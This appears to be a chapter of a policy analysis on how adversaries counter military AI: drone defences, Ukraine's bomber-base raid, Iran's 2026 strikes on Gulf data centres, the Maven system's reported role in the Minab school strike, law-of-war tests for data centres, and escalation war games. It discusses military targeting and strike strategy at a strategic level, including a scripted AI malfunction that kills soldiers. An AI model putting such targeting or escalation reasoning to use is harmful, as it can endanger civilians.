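Defences that don't depend on a drone's radio link still work against self-steering drones. Nets are the simplest. One over a road in Druzhkivka caught a piloted Russian drone, and it would have stopped one steered by software just as well. Both armies have also welded metal cages to tanks and lorries so that the charge explodes before it reaches the armour. Cages add weight and get in the crew's way, and a skilled pilot can look for a gap. They may work better against a drone that simply dives at the middle of the vehicle, at least until its makers program it to find the gaps.

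Smoke blinds both pilots and tracking software, but a pilot may remember where the tank was, or wait, while simple software is more likely to lose its lock. Some kinds of smoke also block thermal cameras. However, the smoke has to be in place within seconds, and a drone without a radio signal gives less warning. Decoys have similar limits to those used in Kosovo. Russia also uses them in attacks, mixing cheap dummy drones with real ones so that Ukraine wastes ammunition.

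Ukraine's main innovation against long-range drones has been the interceptor drone, a small, fast aircraft that rams the attacker or explodes beside it. Ukraine developed it because missiles cost far too much to fire at every Shahed, the Iranian-designed drone that Russia builds as the Geran. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes 2026 as a contest between Russia's growing attacks and these interceptors.

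Russia responded with jet-powered drones, which are harder to intercept. Its use of them rose fivefold in July 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Turns to Harder-to-Intercept Jet Drones as Use Against Ukraine Jumps Fivefold*. Zelensky said that Russia launched 2,730 of them in September and that Ukraine shot down about 55 percent. On 6 December, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said Ukraine was shooting down 80 percent or more of the jet-powered drones, and 95 to 100 percent of ordinary Shaheds, depending on the weather. *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026) reports both men's figures.

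If the two men counted in the same way, an improvement from 55 to 80 percent in about ten weeks is impressive. About 1,230 jet drones got through in September. At 80 percent, about 550 would have got through if Russia had launched the same number. But Russia could get 1,230 through again by launching about 6,140, or 2.25 times as many as in September, and its attacks have been growing. The UN found that civilian deaths in October 2026 were 95 percent higher than a year earlier, although ballistic missiles and other weapons caused some of them.

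The new interception rate also depends on foreign help. American-designed F-16 fighters supplied by Ukraine's partners shoot down 40 percent of the jet drones Ukraine stops, and Drapatyi said they are short of missiles. Ukraine's cheap countermeasure worked against propeller drones, but the faster jet engine forced Ukraine back to an expensive one. Neither the cheap countermeasure nor the faster engine had much to do with how the drones find their targets. A laser called Blysk has shot down its first jet drone, but one success is little evidence of what lasers can do against hundreds.

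### Attacks on crews and factories

An army that can't easily stop a drone can also attack the people who fly it. Rubicon, a Russian drone organisation, has specialised in hunting Ukrainian drone crews since 2024. Experienced pilots take much longer to replace than quadcopters. Radio transmissions can reveal a crew's position, so drones that resist jamming by not using radio also make their crews harder to find. Autonomy could protect crews further by letting them leave soon after launch.

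Both sides also attack each other's arms factories, which are hard to move. Ukraine has repeatedly attacked the complex at Yelabuga, more than 1,000 kilometres inside Russia, where Russia makes Geran drones. Russian attacks on Ukrainian arms makers are one reason The Fourth Law hides the location of its test field. Ukraine has spread much of its small-drone production among many firms and workshops, which is somewhat less efficient but leaves Russia with no single plant worth destroying.

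### The raid on the bomber bases

Ukraine's best-known attack on the source of Russian strikes came on 1 June 2025. For years Russian bombers had launched cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities from far beyond the reach of Ukraine's air defences. Many of the bombers were parked in the open at bases Russia considered too distant to attack.

In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, smuggled small quadcopters into Russia and put them in wooden cabins on lorries. When the lorries were near the airfields, the cabin roofs opened by remote control and the drones flew out. Zelensky said the operation used 117 drones and took 18 months to prepare. The drones hit air bases as far away as Belaya in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine, and Olenya in the Arctic.

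According to the SBU, people flew the drones remotely, but some drones that lost their signal used artificial intelligence to continue along a planned route. The SBU may have had reason to advertise its technology, but jamming does encourage this use of software as a backup for a lost connection.

The SBU claimed to have hit 41 aircraft and caused $7 billion of damage. American officials told Reuters that the raid hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10. Russia's defence ministry admitted only that several aircraft caught fire at two bases. Even by the American count, the drones cost far less than the aircraft they destroyed. If each drone had cost $5,000, probably more than the true price, all 117 would have cost $585,000. Russia cannot simply buy replacements for the two main types of bomber it lost, the Tu-95 and the Tu-22M3, because it no longer makes new airframes for them.

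The raid did less to reduce the attacks on Ukraine. Russia moved bombers to more distant bases and kept firing missiles. Within a week it launched more than 400 drones and about 40 missiles in one night, and in July 2025 it launched more than 6,000 long-range drones. Destroying bombers does not stop those drones, which take off from simple launchers on the ground. Attacking the source works best when it is scarce and hard to replace, so it works better against bombers than against launchers for cheap drones.

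The Tu-95 bomber also carries nuclear cruise missiles and is part of Russia's strategic nuclear force, together with submarines and land-based missiles. The Tu-22M3 bomber can carry nuclear weapons too. Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, allows Russia to use nuclear weapons in response to attacks on critical military sites if the damage would disrupt its ability to retaliate with them. Keith Kellogg, then President Donald Trump's envoy for Ukraine, warned after the raid that the risk was rising sharply.

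Russia answered with conventional weapons and had good reasons not to use nuclear ones. The raid left its submarines and land-based missiles, which carry most of its nuclear warheads, untouched, and Ukraine has no nuclear weapons to follow up with. Russia had also been using the targeted aircraft in a conventional bombing campaign, which made them an obvious military objective.

The same restraint might not hold elsewhere. If a nuclear-armed state, or a country it was protecting, attacked bombers in this way, the victim would have to consider that a nuclear strike might follow. If a small drone were launched from a lorry near the base, the victim would have only minutes to work out who had sent it. A weaker state choosing a target for its military value may also have no way of knowing how much its opponent's nuclear planners rely on that target.

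### How long an advantage lasts

Patt told Congress that a new weapon in Ukraine was at its best for only about two weeks before countermeasures appeared. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) says that ZALA, which makes Russia's Lancet loitering munition, responds within weeks to problems that crews report, and that Ukraine's Brave1 programme moves commercial technology into combat about as fast. Ruzic contrasts this with the five to ten years that Western programmes typically take.

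A design can be changed in weeks, but an army takes longer to adapt. Ukraine needed months to raise its interception rate against jet drones, and its National Guard did not fly mostly fibre-optic drones until about two years after Russia introduced them. A trick can therefore be obsolete on one part of the front and still work on another.

The Lancet probably costs well above what its claimed hit rate suggests for each vehicle it destroys. By mid-2024 Russia claimed that 77.7 percent of Lancets hit their targets, and open-source trackers had recorded about 2,800 strikes. At $30,000 to $35,000 per Lancet, that rate implies a cost of $39,000 to $45,000 per hit, very little for a weapon that can wreck a howitzer worth millions. But crews have more reason to publish a video of a hit than of a miss, and a hit does not always destroy the target.

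Each side learns a good deal from the other's wreckage. Russian specialists who examined captured Bumblebees praised the components and warned that the technology would prove effective. The unencrypted computer from Zaporizhzhia gave Ukraine something more useful, a list of the objects the drone was searching for. A defender with such a list could cover those objects or build dummies of them, though a software update could make the list obsolete. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) also reports that the recognition code was readable. An army that sends autonomous weapons over enemy territory should expect to lose some intact. Encryption matters more for these weapons than for piloted drones because they carry the software that chooses their targets.

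### Lessons that cross borders

*Adaptation War*, a report from SCSP, an American think tank on technology and security, argues that Russia, China, Iran and North Korea have built a shared market in military knowledge, so that each can learn from the others' experience without having fought itself. The report does not call them an alliance, and it notes that the links between them have limits.

The evidence of sharing between Russia and its partners is strongest for equipment. Iran supplied Russia with Shahed drones in 2022 and then helped it build them. Russia has since fitted versions with jet engines, cameras and navigation that is harder to jam. North Korean soldiers fought alongside the Russians in the Kursk region from late 2024 and faced Ukrainian drones there. It is much less clear how much Russia has told its partners about tactics or its newest guidance software. A government may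 prefer not to share effective technology, since an opponent could recover it from any weapon an ally fires.

Ukraine shares lessons with its partners too. In July 2025 it opened a programme that lets foreign companies test weapons in combat, and Ruzic reports that German contractors now send software updates directly to the front. British deliveries of drones to Ukraine rose from 10,000 in 2024 to 100,000 in 2025. In exchange for equipment and money, Ukraine gives its partners data that no peacetime test could provide.

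This kind of sharing weakens the usual assumption that a weaker adversary knows nothing about a new weapon when it first faces it. Iran has not faced Ukraine's jammers or interceptors, but it can learn from Russia, which has sent thousands of drones against them. New weapons in Ukraine keep the advantage of surprise for only a few weeks, and a stronger state that plans on the same may get even less time against an opponent whose partners have already seen something similar.

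## Iran's strikes on Gulf data centres in 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran could not match their air forces, so it fired drones and missiles at the Gulf states that host American troops. From the second day, its targets included Amazon data centres. No military is known to have deliberately bombed a commercial data centre before. Armed forces increasingly run AI on computers they rent there, so the strikes are an early test of whether a weaker adversary can degrade military AI by destroying the hardware it runs on.

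### Maven and the school in Minab

American planners relied on the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built for the Pentagon. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, it helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have struck without it.

Maven is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how it identified priority targets and helped choose weapons for them. Maven used Anthropic's model Claude, but accounts of Claude's role differ. The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest.

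On the first morning of the war, three strikes hit a compound in the southern city of Minab that contained the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school. According to Just Security, the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room after the first strike, and the second strike hit that room. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, and Iranian state media reported 182. Missile fragments were consistent with an American Tomahawk, which no other country in the war is known to use. As of late October 2026, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry.

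Few dispute that the intelligence was years out of date. The site had once been a military facility, but satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. The Chinese broadcaster CCTV, citing American media, reported in September that an American analyst had noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

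The role of AI is much less clear. CCTV reported that Pentagon investigators listed over-reliance on AI among the causes, because some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir responded that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it. The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* reports that three sources also blamed staff, telling CNN that they had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site, while the retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision.

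Most of these accounts could be true together. Software can recommend a bad target because its data is old, and a person can approve the target because the software recommended it. The speed of the campaign is a poor excuse for relying on old data. Spending an hour on fresh satellite images for each of 1,000 targets would take 125 analysts one eight-hour shift. The US military helped choose when the war started, so it could presumably have arranged this beforehand.

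### What Iran hit

Before dawn on 1 March, Shahed 136 drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone came down near a third Amazon data centre, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Amazon confirmed all three incidents within two days. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* notes that the Bahrain drone may have narrowly missed the building or been aimed at something else. The attacks did not require autonomous weapons because data centres are fixed targets.

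The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from firefighting did further damage. Banking, payment, ride-hailing and food-delivery apps stopped working across the region.

Amazon's cloud is supposed to survive the loss of a building. Each region is divided into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres, and customers can keep copies of their data in several zones. Suppose each of three zones has a 1 percent chance of a disabling accident in a given year (an invented figure). If the accidents are independent, the chance of losing all three zones that year is 0.01³, or one in a million. But an enemy who can hit one zone can probably hit the others too. If there is a 2 percent chance that year of a war that destroys all three, that is 20,000 times the chance of losing them all to accidents.

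The first strikes knocked out two of Amazon's three zones in the UAE, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. In April an attack disrupted a second zone in Bahrain and took the whole Bahrain region offline. On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones (Markovic 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). It was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. Most customers had already moved to other regions, using backups or data they could still reach.

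The attack that Iran claimed in July is harder to confirm. On 21 July the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the branch of Iran's armed forces behind the strikes, said it had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with several cruise missiles. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent evidence the next day, and neither Amazon nor American or Bahraini officials had confirmed the attack. In August CNN treated it as fact and cited satellite images of extensive damage, in an article republished as Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). But Iran had already damaged Amazon's facilities in Bahrain, so the images do not show when the damage happened. The missiles may well have hit, but Amazon's Bahrain cloud region had already been offline for months, so the outage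 is not evidence of a July strike and the claim that the missiles destroyed a working data hub is wrong.

### An attack on military computing?

Iran gave military reasons for the strikes. State television said the March strikes were meant to identify the data centres' role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities. After the July attack, the IRGC said Amazon provided cloud services to American military intelligence.

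Amazon shares a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract with Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* says that Maven runs on Amazon's cloud. But that cloud consists of hundreds of buildings around the world, and there is no public evidence that the ones Iran hit did any military work. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that the same cloud served Gulf banks and processed American targeting data. This may be true of Amazon's network as a whole, but it does not show that any one building in the UAE did both.

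American rules make it less likely that the US military was using the Gulf data centres. Cloud contractors must keep military data inside the United States unless it is on Pentagon premises or an official authorises an exception. The Intercept (2026) reports that Microsoft serves the Pentagon from dedicated data centres in Iowa and Virginia, and that Amazon has similar ones at undisclosed locations. The best argument for military use in the Gulf is that a force that needs answers within moments may want computers nearby to reduce latency, the delay while data travels. For this reason, according to Just Security, any military use there would more likely have been for running AI than for storing data.

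RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the buildings handled military work. The July attack is further evidence against the military explanation. Amazon's public status page had shown Bahrain as unavailable for months, so Iran had little reason to expect more missiles to disrupt any military computing there.

### Economic pressure

Iran also attacked refineries, oil exports and tourist attractions in the Gulf. Data centres fit this pattern because the Gulf states have spent heavily to attract American technology companies and reduce their dependence on oil, and they need investors to think the region is safe. In March Iranian media published a list of 29 technology sites that the IRGC considered legitimate targets, including sites owned by Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir. In April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, a $30 billion AI data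 centre under construction near Abu Dhabi. The video included a map purportedly showing the data centre's location, which was not public. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

Even the July attack makes some sense as economic pressure. Hitting an offline site again warns Amazon not to rebuild it and other companies not to take its place. This explanation is weaker because it would fit an attack on almost anything valuable. But it explains the choice of an American technology company better than the military explanation does, given how little Iran probably knew about what the computers were doing.

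Iran's strikes have so far changed how the Gulf builds data centres more than whether it builds them. Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plan for a five-gigawatt AI campus, which includes Stargate UAE (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, Straits Times, 2026). The single site of 26 square kilometres would probably be replaced by a network of sites around the country, some of them underground, with interceptors and jammers against drones. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said in the same report that work was progressing as planned. A speaker at a forum in June said that major companies "aren't going to walk away" from the Gulf (Combs, *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region*, 2026).

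People at such a forum have reason to sound confident, and G42 has reason to reassure its partners. Insurers have less reason to do either, and CNN found that insurance for data centres was becoming much more expensive and sometimes unavailable. Reuters could not determine how much the new design would add to the cost of the Emirati campus, so it is too early to say how much economic damage Iran has done. But the UAE, a very rich state, has apparently decided to scatter and bury its most ambitious project because of attacks by a few drones, much as the Yugoslav army once scattered its tanks.

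### Retaliation in kind

Iran's first strikes on Gulf data centres do not appear to have been retaliation for attacks on Iranian ones. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March, four days after Iran's first attack. RUSI mentions physical and cyber attacks on Iran's digital infrastructure but does not date them, so an earlier cyberattack could have been part of Iran's motive.

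The IRGC described the July attack on an Amazon data centre as retaliation for an American strike on the Darkhovin nuclear power plant, which was still under construction. It also cited Amazon's military work. Because the data centre was already offline, attacking it may have let Iran announce a dramatic response while doing little new harm. That would be restraint, but Iran may instead have wanted to finish destroying the building.

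Economic pressure fits the evidence best of the three explanations. Retaliation helps explain the timing in July, and Iran probably hoped for a military effect but did not count on one.

### Did the strikes weaken the US military?

There is no public evidence that Iran's 2026 strikes on Gulf data centres affected US military operations. The US military did not disclose whether they had, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, and it would have had good reason to hide any damage.

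The pace of American strikes gives a rough check on whether Iran's attacks on the data centres slowed the campaign. Klare reports more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days. If 1,000 of those were struck on the first day, the other 37 days averaged about 324 a day. Al-Monitor (2026) cites a similar estimate of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. The American campaign clearly did not collapse, but this is weak evidence that Iran's attacks had no effect. Iran hit the data centres on the second day, which leaves only one earlier day for comparison, and an air force can strike unusually many targets on the first day of a war because it has prepared them in advance. The totals also would not show whether analysts waited longer for results or chose worse targets.

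The location of military computing is better evidence. If the important systems ran in the United States, Iran's drones could not reach them, just as North Vietnam could not reach the computer centre in Thailand that ran Igloo White. Even if some work ran in the Gulf, cloud companies can move it to another region fairly quickly. Iran may have forced its opponents to use interceptors to defend more sites, which would be a real military burden, but attacks on hotels would have the same effect.

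Autonomous weapons are even harder to disrupt by attacking data centres than decision-support systems like Maven. Maven needs data centres all the time because it combines large amounts of intelligence from many sources, whereas an autonomous drone carries its own computer. The computers on the Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia cost a few hundred dollars, and destroying a data centre would not have stopped those drones in flight. It could slow the retraining that lets such weapons recognise new decoys and camouflage, but an army can retrain them on another continent. Amazon's customers were mostly able to move elsewhere, so a weaker adversary would have to destroy a large share of its opponent's computing or find the few sites that hold something irreplaceable.

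### When a data centre is a military objective

Under the law of war, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Like the ban on human shields, this test is customary law, so it binds Iran, Israel and the United States.

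For a data centre, the first part mostly depends on current or planned use. A building that processes intelligence or runs military AI would qualify, while one that stores park rangers' personnel files would not, so a contract between Amazon and the Pentagon does not make every Amazon building a target. An Amazon data centre in Indiana helped to train Claude, but lawyers quoted by The Intercept and Just Security think it could become a target only if it is still doing relevant work, such as training a model for current operations.

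Backups complicate the second part, because destroying one building may achieve very little if the enemy has copies of its data elsewhere. Just Security argues that the advantage is still definite but smaller, which matters later when an attacker weighs it against civilian harm. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026) likewise says that backups should not affect whether an advantage exists. This view seems generous to the attacker, because an advantage is hard to call definite if it disappears within minutes as work moves to another region.

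The prevailing view is that an attacker who is unsure whether a data centre is a military target must treat it as civilian. An attacker also may not bomb a data centre to find out what it does, which is what Iranian state television seemed to describe. Moffet and Travers conclude that Iran's strikes were probably war crimes. Just Security is more cautious, but agrees that the strikes were unlawful if no military was using the buildings or was almost certain to use them. On the public evidence, that is the more likely case. Moffet and Travers think there is too little information to judge the attacks on Tehran, although SMEX, a digital-rights group, says one of the data centres there was reportedly linked to the IRGC.

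If a building is used for both military and civilian work, the whole building can become a military objective. Lawyers disagree about whether an attacker must then count damage to the civilian part. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of a data centre's 100 server racks do military work. On the American and Israeli view, the attacker need not count damage to the other 95, because the whole building is a single military objective. The Red Cross would count them, and would expect the attacker to consider a more precise method, such as a cyberattack on the military servers. If Amazon's data centres had held any American military servers, the American view would therefore have given Iran more freedom to bomb them.

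The attacker must also weigh harm outside the building. Deaths, injuries and physical damage count, including indirect harm that the attacker could foresee, such as deaths in a hospital that loses its patient records. Inconvenience does not count, so a failed banking app would matter only if it led to something like severe hunger. It is unsettled whether a system that merely stops working counts as damaged, or whether data counts as an object. The permanent loss of a Bahraini company's records could therefore be excluded, even though it may hurt the company more than a broken window, which does count.

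States that use commercial data centres for military work must also take feasible precautions to protect civilians under their control from attack, which could mean keeping that work in separate buildings. Separating it only by software does not help because, as Lawfare points out, military and civilian data may still sit on the same hardware. A cloud company that hides which of its buildings are used for military work makes those buildings harder to find, but it also gives an enemy an excuse to suspect all of the company's buildings.

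### Widening the war

Iran widened the war in two steps. On 28 February it fired hundreds of drones and missiles at neighbouring countries, including the UAE and Bahrain. The next day it added commercial data centres to its targets. Both steps were horizontal escalation, but only the second introduced a new kind of target, since American bases and oil facilities were already familiar targets in the region.

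Four days later, the US and Israel bombed data centres in Tehran. This looks like a reply, and Moffet and Travers describe it as one, but US forces were hitting hundreds of targets a day and might have bombed a data centre linked to the IRGC anyway. Within a week, both sides had attacked data centres, which neither was known to have bombed before. By July, according to Just Security, Iran was answering strikes on its infrastructure in kind, including by attacking power and desalination plants in Kuwait.

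The pressure on the Gulf states did not stop the American campaign. A ceasefire was in place by May, but there is no good evidence that the data-centre strikes helped bring it about, and fighting resumed in July. Responsible Statecraft reports that the Gulf states had privately signalled concern about the war even though they hosted American bases. Iran could hope to turn that concern into pressure on Washington. But the Gulf states' AI projects also tie them to the United States, because they had to cut links with Chinese technology to get American chips. Attacks on those projects may make them want the war to end but also more dependent on American air defences.

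UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, worries that such strikes could spread much further. An army can run its systems in any country with a data centre, including a neutral one, and if it keeps copies in five countries, its opponent has a reason to attack all five. The opponent would often have to guess which data centres the army uses, as Iran probably did, and a wrong guess could bring a new country into the war for no military gain.

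The UAE's revised plans might reduce that guesswork at home. Officials are considering putting the most sensitive facilities, including those that hold military data, inside mountains in the north. This would separate them from civilian computing, as the lawyers recommend, but it would also make them much clearer military objectives. Their protection would then depend on rock and air defences instead of an attacker's uncertainty about what was inside.

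## What war games show about escalation

Iran responded to American and Israeli bombing partly by attacking data centres in the Gulf. Few weaker adversaries have faced autonomous weapons, so there is little evidence on whether others would also widen a war. Researchers therefore use war games, in which players take the roles of officers or officials in an invented crisis and decide what to do. The researchers can then rerun the crisis with one detail changed.

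### Losing a drone and losing a crew

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested whether the lack of a crew could explain such a difference.

The players were 28 people with American military experience, in seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to advise a US commander after a fictional state, Katunia, shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 Liberty and that all four people on board had died.

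The Predator teams preferred diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights, or a show of force, and none proposed a military strike. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one team agreed. All three Liberty teams proposed strikes but tried to keep them limited. One chose a single missile site as its target.

If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were always going to propose strikes, the chance that exactly those three would get the Liberty would be 1 in 35, or about 3 percent. So the result is probably not luck. But the loss of the Liberty also involved four deaths, so the teams may have been responding to those rather than to the type of aircraft. A follow-up survey of 158 US officers separated the two effects. The officers favoured a stronger response to the loss of a crewed aircraft even when the pilot had been rescued or captured.

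Lin-Greenberg expects this restraint to weaken if losses mount, and sooner in a state with few drones. Restraint can also encourage attacks. In another of Lin-Greenberg's games, players were more willing to shoot down a drone when they expected no retaliation.

The Predator was also an old, remote-controlled model, and one player joked that Katunia was helping to retire it. Another said that losing an extremely sensitive aircraft might justify sending special forces or bombing the wreckage. An autonomous weapon carries the software that chooses its targets, so its owner may worry more about where it falls.

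### When both sides field machines

In a 2020 game by RAND, an American research institute, every side had autonomous systems. Yuna Wong, who led the work, describes the scenario in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China dominates East Asia, and the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy institute, gives an account of the main moves:

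1. American and Japanese warships exercised near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their missile defences set to full autonomy. China just watched.
2. On the advice of its AI, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players saw no point to this, and the blockade failed.
3. China then tried to keep Japanese civilian ships in port and sank an uncrewed cargo ship.
4. The United States and Japan sent anti-submarine forces, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft.
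5. The United States and Japan sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.
6. China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew.

Wong says that the first deaths "really raised the temperature". In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), RAND also concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. The Sasakawa account gives more weight to the Americans' misreading of the blockade and to China's apparent belief that sinking uncrewed craft carried little risk. The decision to sink the submarine came only after several such losses, which fits Lin-Greenberg's warning about restraint weakening. A single game can't show which cause mattered most.

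RAND reasoned that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines are exposed to attack, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people are exposed. In a war between an army with autonomous drones and an armed group, the army's machines would make many of the decisions, and most of the exposed people would be on the other side. RAND's reasoning implies that this combination is dangerous, although the game did not include it.

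*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger game, run at Stanford University with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The teams advised the US president in a crisis between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. They first set rules for a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied whether they described the weapon as more or less accurate and its crew as well or poorly trained. The president then used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and a misfire caused casualties among the militia. Finally, each team planned its response to China, which wanted either to escalate or to keep the status quo.

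China's attitude affected what the teams chose, while the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. Accuracy may still matter, because with about 24 teams on each side of the comparison, the game could reliably detect only a very large difference, such as 30 percent of teams choosing an action in one group and 70 percent in the other. A more important limitation is that the researchers scripted China's reaction to the misfire, so the game shows how Americans manage a crisis after their weapon kills people, but not how the victims' side would respond.

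In a later version of the game, participants played Chinese leaders with an AI system that could coordinate their ships' defences. Keating, who took part, reports in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026) that every group insisted on human approval before the system fired, however dangerous the crisis became. In the script, the system still malfunctioned and killed American soldiers.

### The Baltic workshop and the nuclear option

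The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, held an off-the-record workshop in Washington on how adversaries might counter military AI. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) describes the scenario, in which large numbers of AI-enabled drones launch a fast and lethal attack on the Baltic region. Policy experts and scholars discussed seven possible responses and ranked them by how escalatory they seemed.

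The participants generally put diplomacy and electronic warfare first, often together, followed by conventional strikes, cyberattacks and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They thought economic sanctions were too slow for an immediate response. They put a nuclear weapon designed to produce an electromagnetic pulse last, as the least likely and most escalatory choice.

They also thought escalation would depend on the target, the physical damage and the casualties, not on the use of AI. They considered nearby enemy troops more escalatory than an AI-powered swarm. This agrees with the games in which deaths changed the players' behaviour. But these are expert opinions from a discussion, and a proper test would have presented other participants with the same attack by piloted drones. Kunertova accepts that AI's speed and opacity could cause accidental escalation, for example because a malfunction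 can look like enemy interference.

The nuclear option was on the list because jamming does little against a drone that needs no radio link, while an electromagnetic pulse can damage the drone's circuits. Every nuclear explosion produces such a pulse, and computers are among the equipment most likely to fail. The effects can last seconds or be permanent. A burst at an altitude below 30 kilometres affects electronics within about 5 to 16 kilometres, while one at very high altitude can affect electronics across a continent.

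A small nuclear weapon would be a bad choice for air defence. Its effect on modern electronics is hard to predict, it would harm civilians, and the other side could not tell it from a large one. The participants feared that using one would break the taboo on nuclear use, encourage more countries to build nuclear weapons and make a larger nuclear strike more likely. They agreed that using one over NATO territory would be unacceptable.

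That consensus is good evidence of what NATO would refuse to do, but much weaker evidence of what a nuclear-armed opponent would do if it were losing. Kunertova describes a scenario she considers less likely but more dangerous, in which Russia feels outmatched by NATO's AI and comes to regard a nuclear pulse as a form of electronic warfare. James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist quoted by Keating, worries that if AI let the United States win a war over Taiwan quickly, China would be under pressure to use nuclear weapons right away. Most weaker adversaries have no nuclear weapons, so this danger concerns only a few states, but nuclear use is by far the worst outcome in any of these exercises.

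### Cheaper force, cheaper threats and faster attacks

Many researchers expect machines to make leaders more willing to use force. UNIDIR (2023) warned that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force by making operations look less risky. Lin-Greenberg has since argued that drones lead to more frequent but generally less intense confrontations, according to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*.

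These effects pull in opposite directions, so the overall risk depends on their sizes. Suppose a state flies ten crewed missions a year over a rival, each with a 2 percent chance of starting a war. The yearly risk is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. If it switches to drones and flies 50 missions, each with a 0.5 percent chance, the risk is about 22 percent. Each mission is four times safer, but the year as a whole is more dangerous. (All these figures are invented.)

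The effect of machines on threats is less clear. On the traditional view, a threat is convincing when making it requires a sacrifice or risk that a bluffer would not accept. Stationing soldiers in an ally's territory shows that a government would have to respond if they were killed, which stationing drones does not. RAND's players gave this view some support when they found that crewed systems might deter better. But Amy Zegart, a Stanford political scientist, argues in Stanford FSI's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds* that drones can make threats more credible because a state can sustain them through a long conflict.

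*Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats* argues that the effect of autonomy on threats depends on the balance of power. Between equals, autonomy changes little because each side can still do the other great harm. In an unequal conflict, the stronger state can carry out its threat with little harm to itself, so the weaker side has reason to believe it. This seems right, but the weaker side may believe the attack will come and still doubt that its opponent would keep fighting once its own people began to die. A credible threat could then encourage the weaker side to resist by targeting those people.

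A state can also make a threat credible by giving up control. The political scientist Michael Horowitz imagined President Kennedy enforcing the 1962 blockade of Cuba with weapons programmed to fire on any Soviet ship that crossed the line. The Soviets might have believed a threat that needed no further order from Kennedy, but a software error could have started a war. RAND's players used a milder version of this idea when they changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve.

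CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fear of a "flash war", in which autonomous systems react to one another faster than people can intervene. A side that expects to have no time to respond may prefer to strike first.

A weaker side faces a different temptation to strike first. Suppose one army has 100 drones and its opponent has 20, and each drone used in a surprise attack destroys an average of 0.6 enemy drones on the ground. The stronger army needs about 34 drones to destroy all 20. If the weaker army uses all 20, it destroys about 12 and still faces 88. It has reason to use its drones before it loses them, but a scarcer target, such as a bomber or a command post, would be a better choice than other drones. Hiding drones in many places reduces the pressure to use them early.

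*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that nuclear-armed states are more likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways if they doubt that their nuclear weapons would survive a first strike. The weaker of two nuclear powers will usually have more reason to doubt this.

### The same crisis from the weaker side

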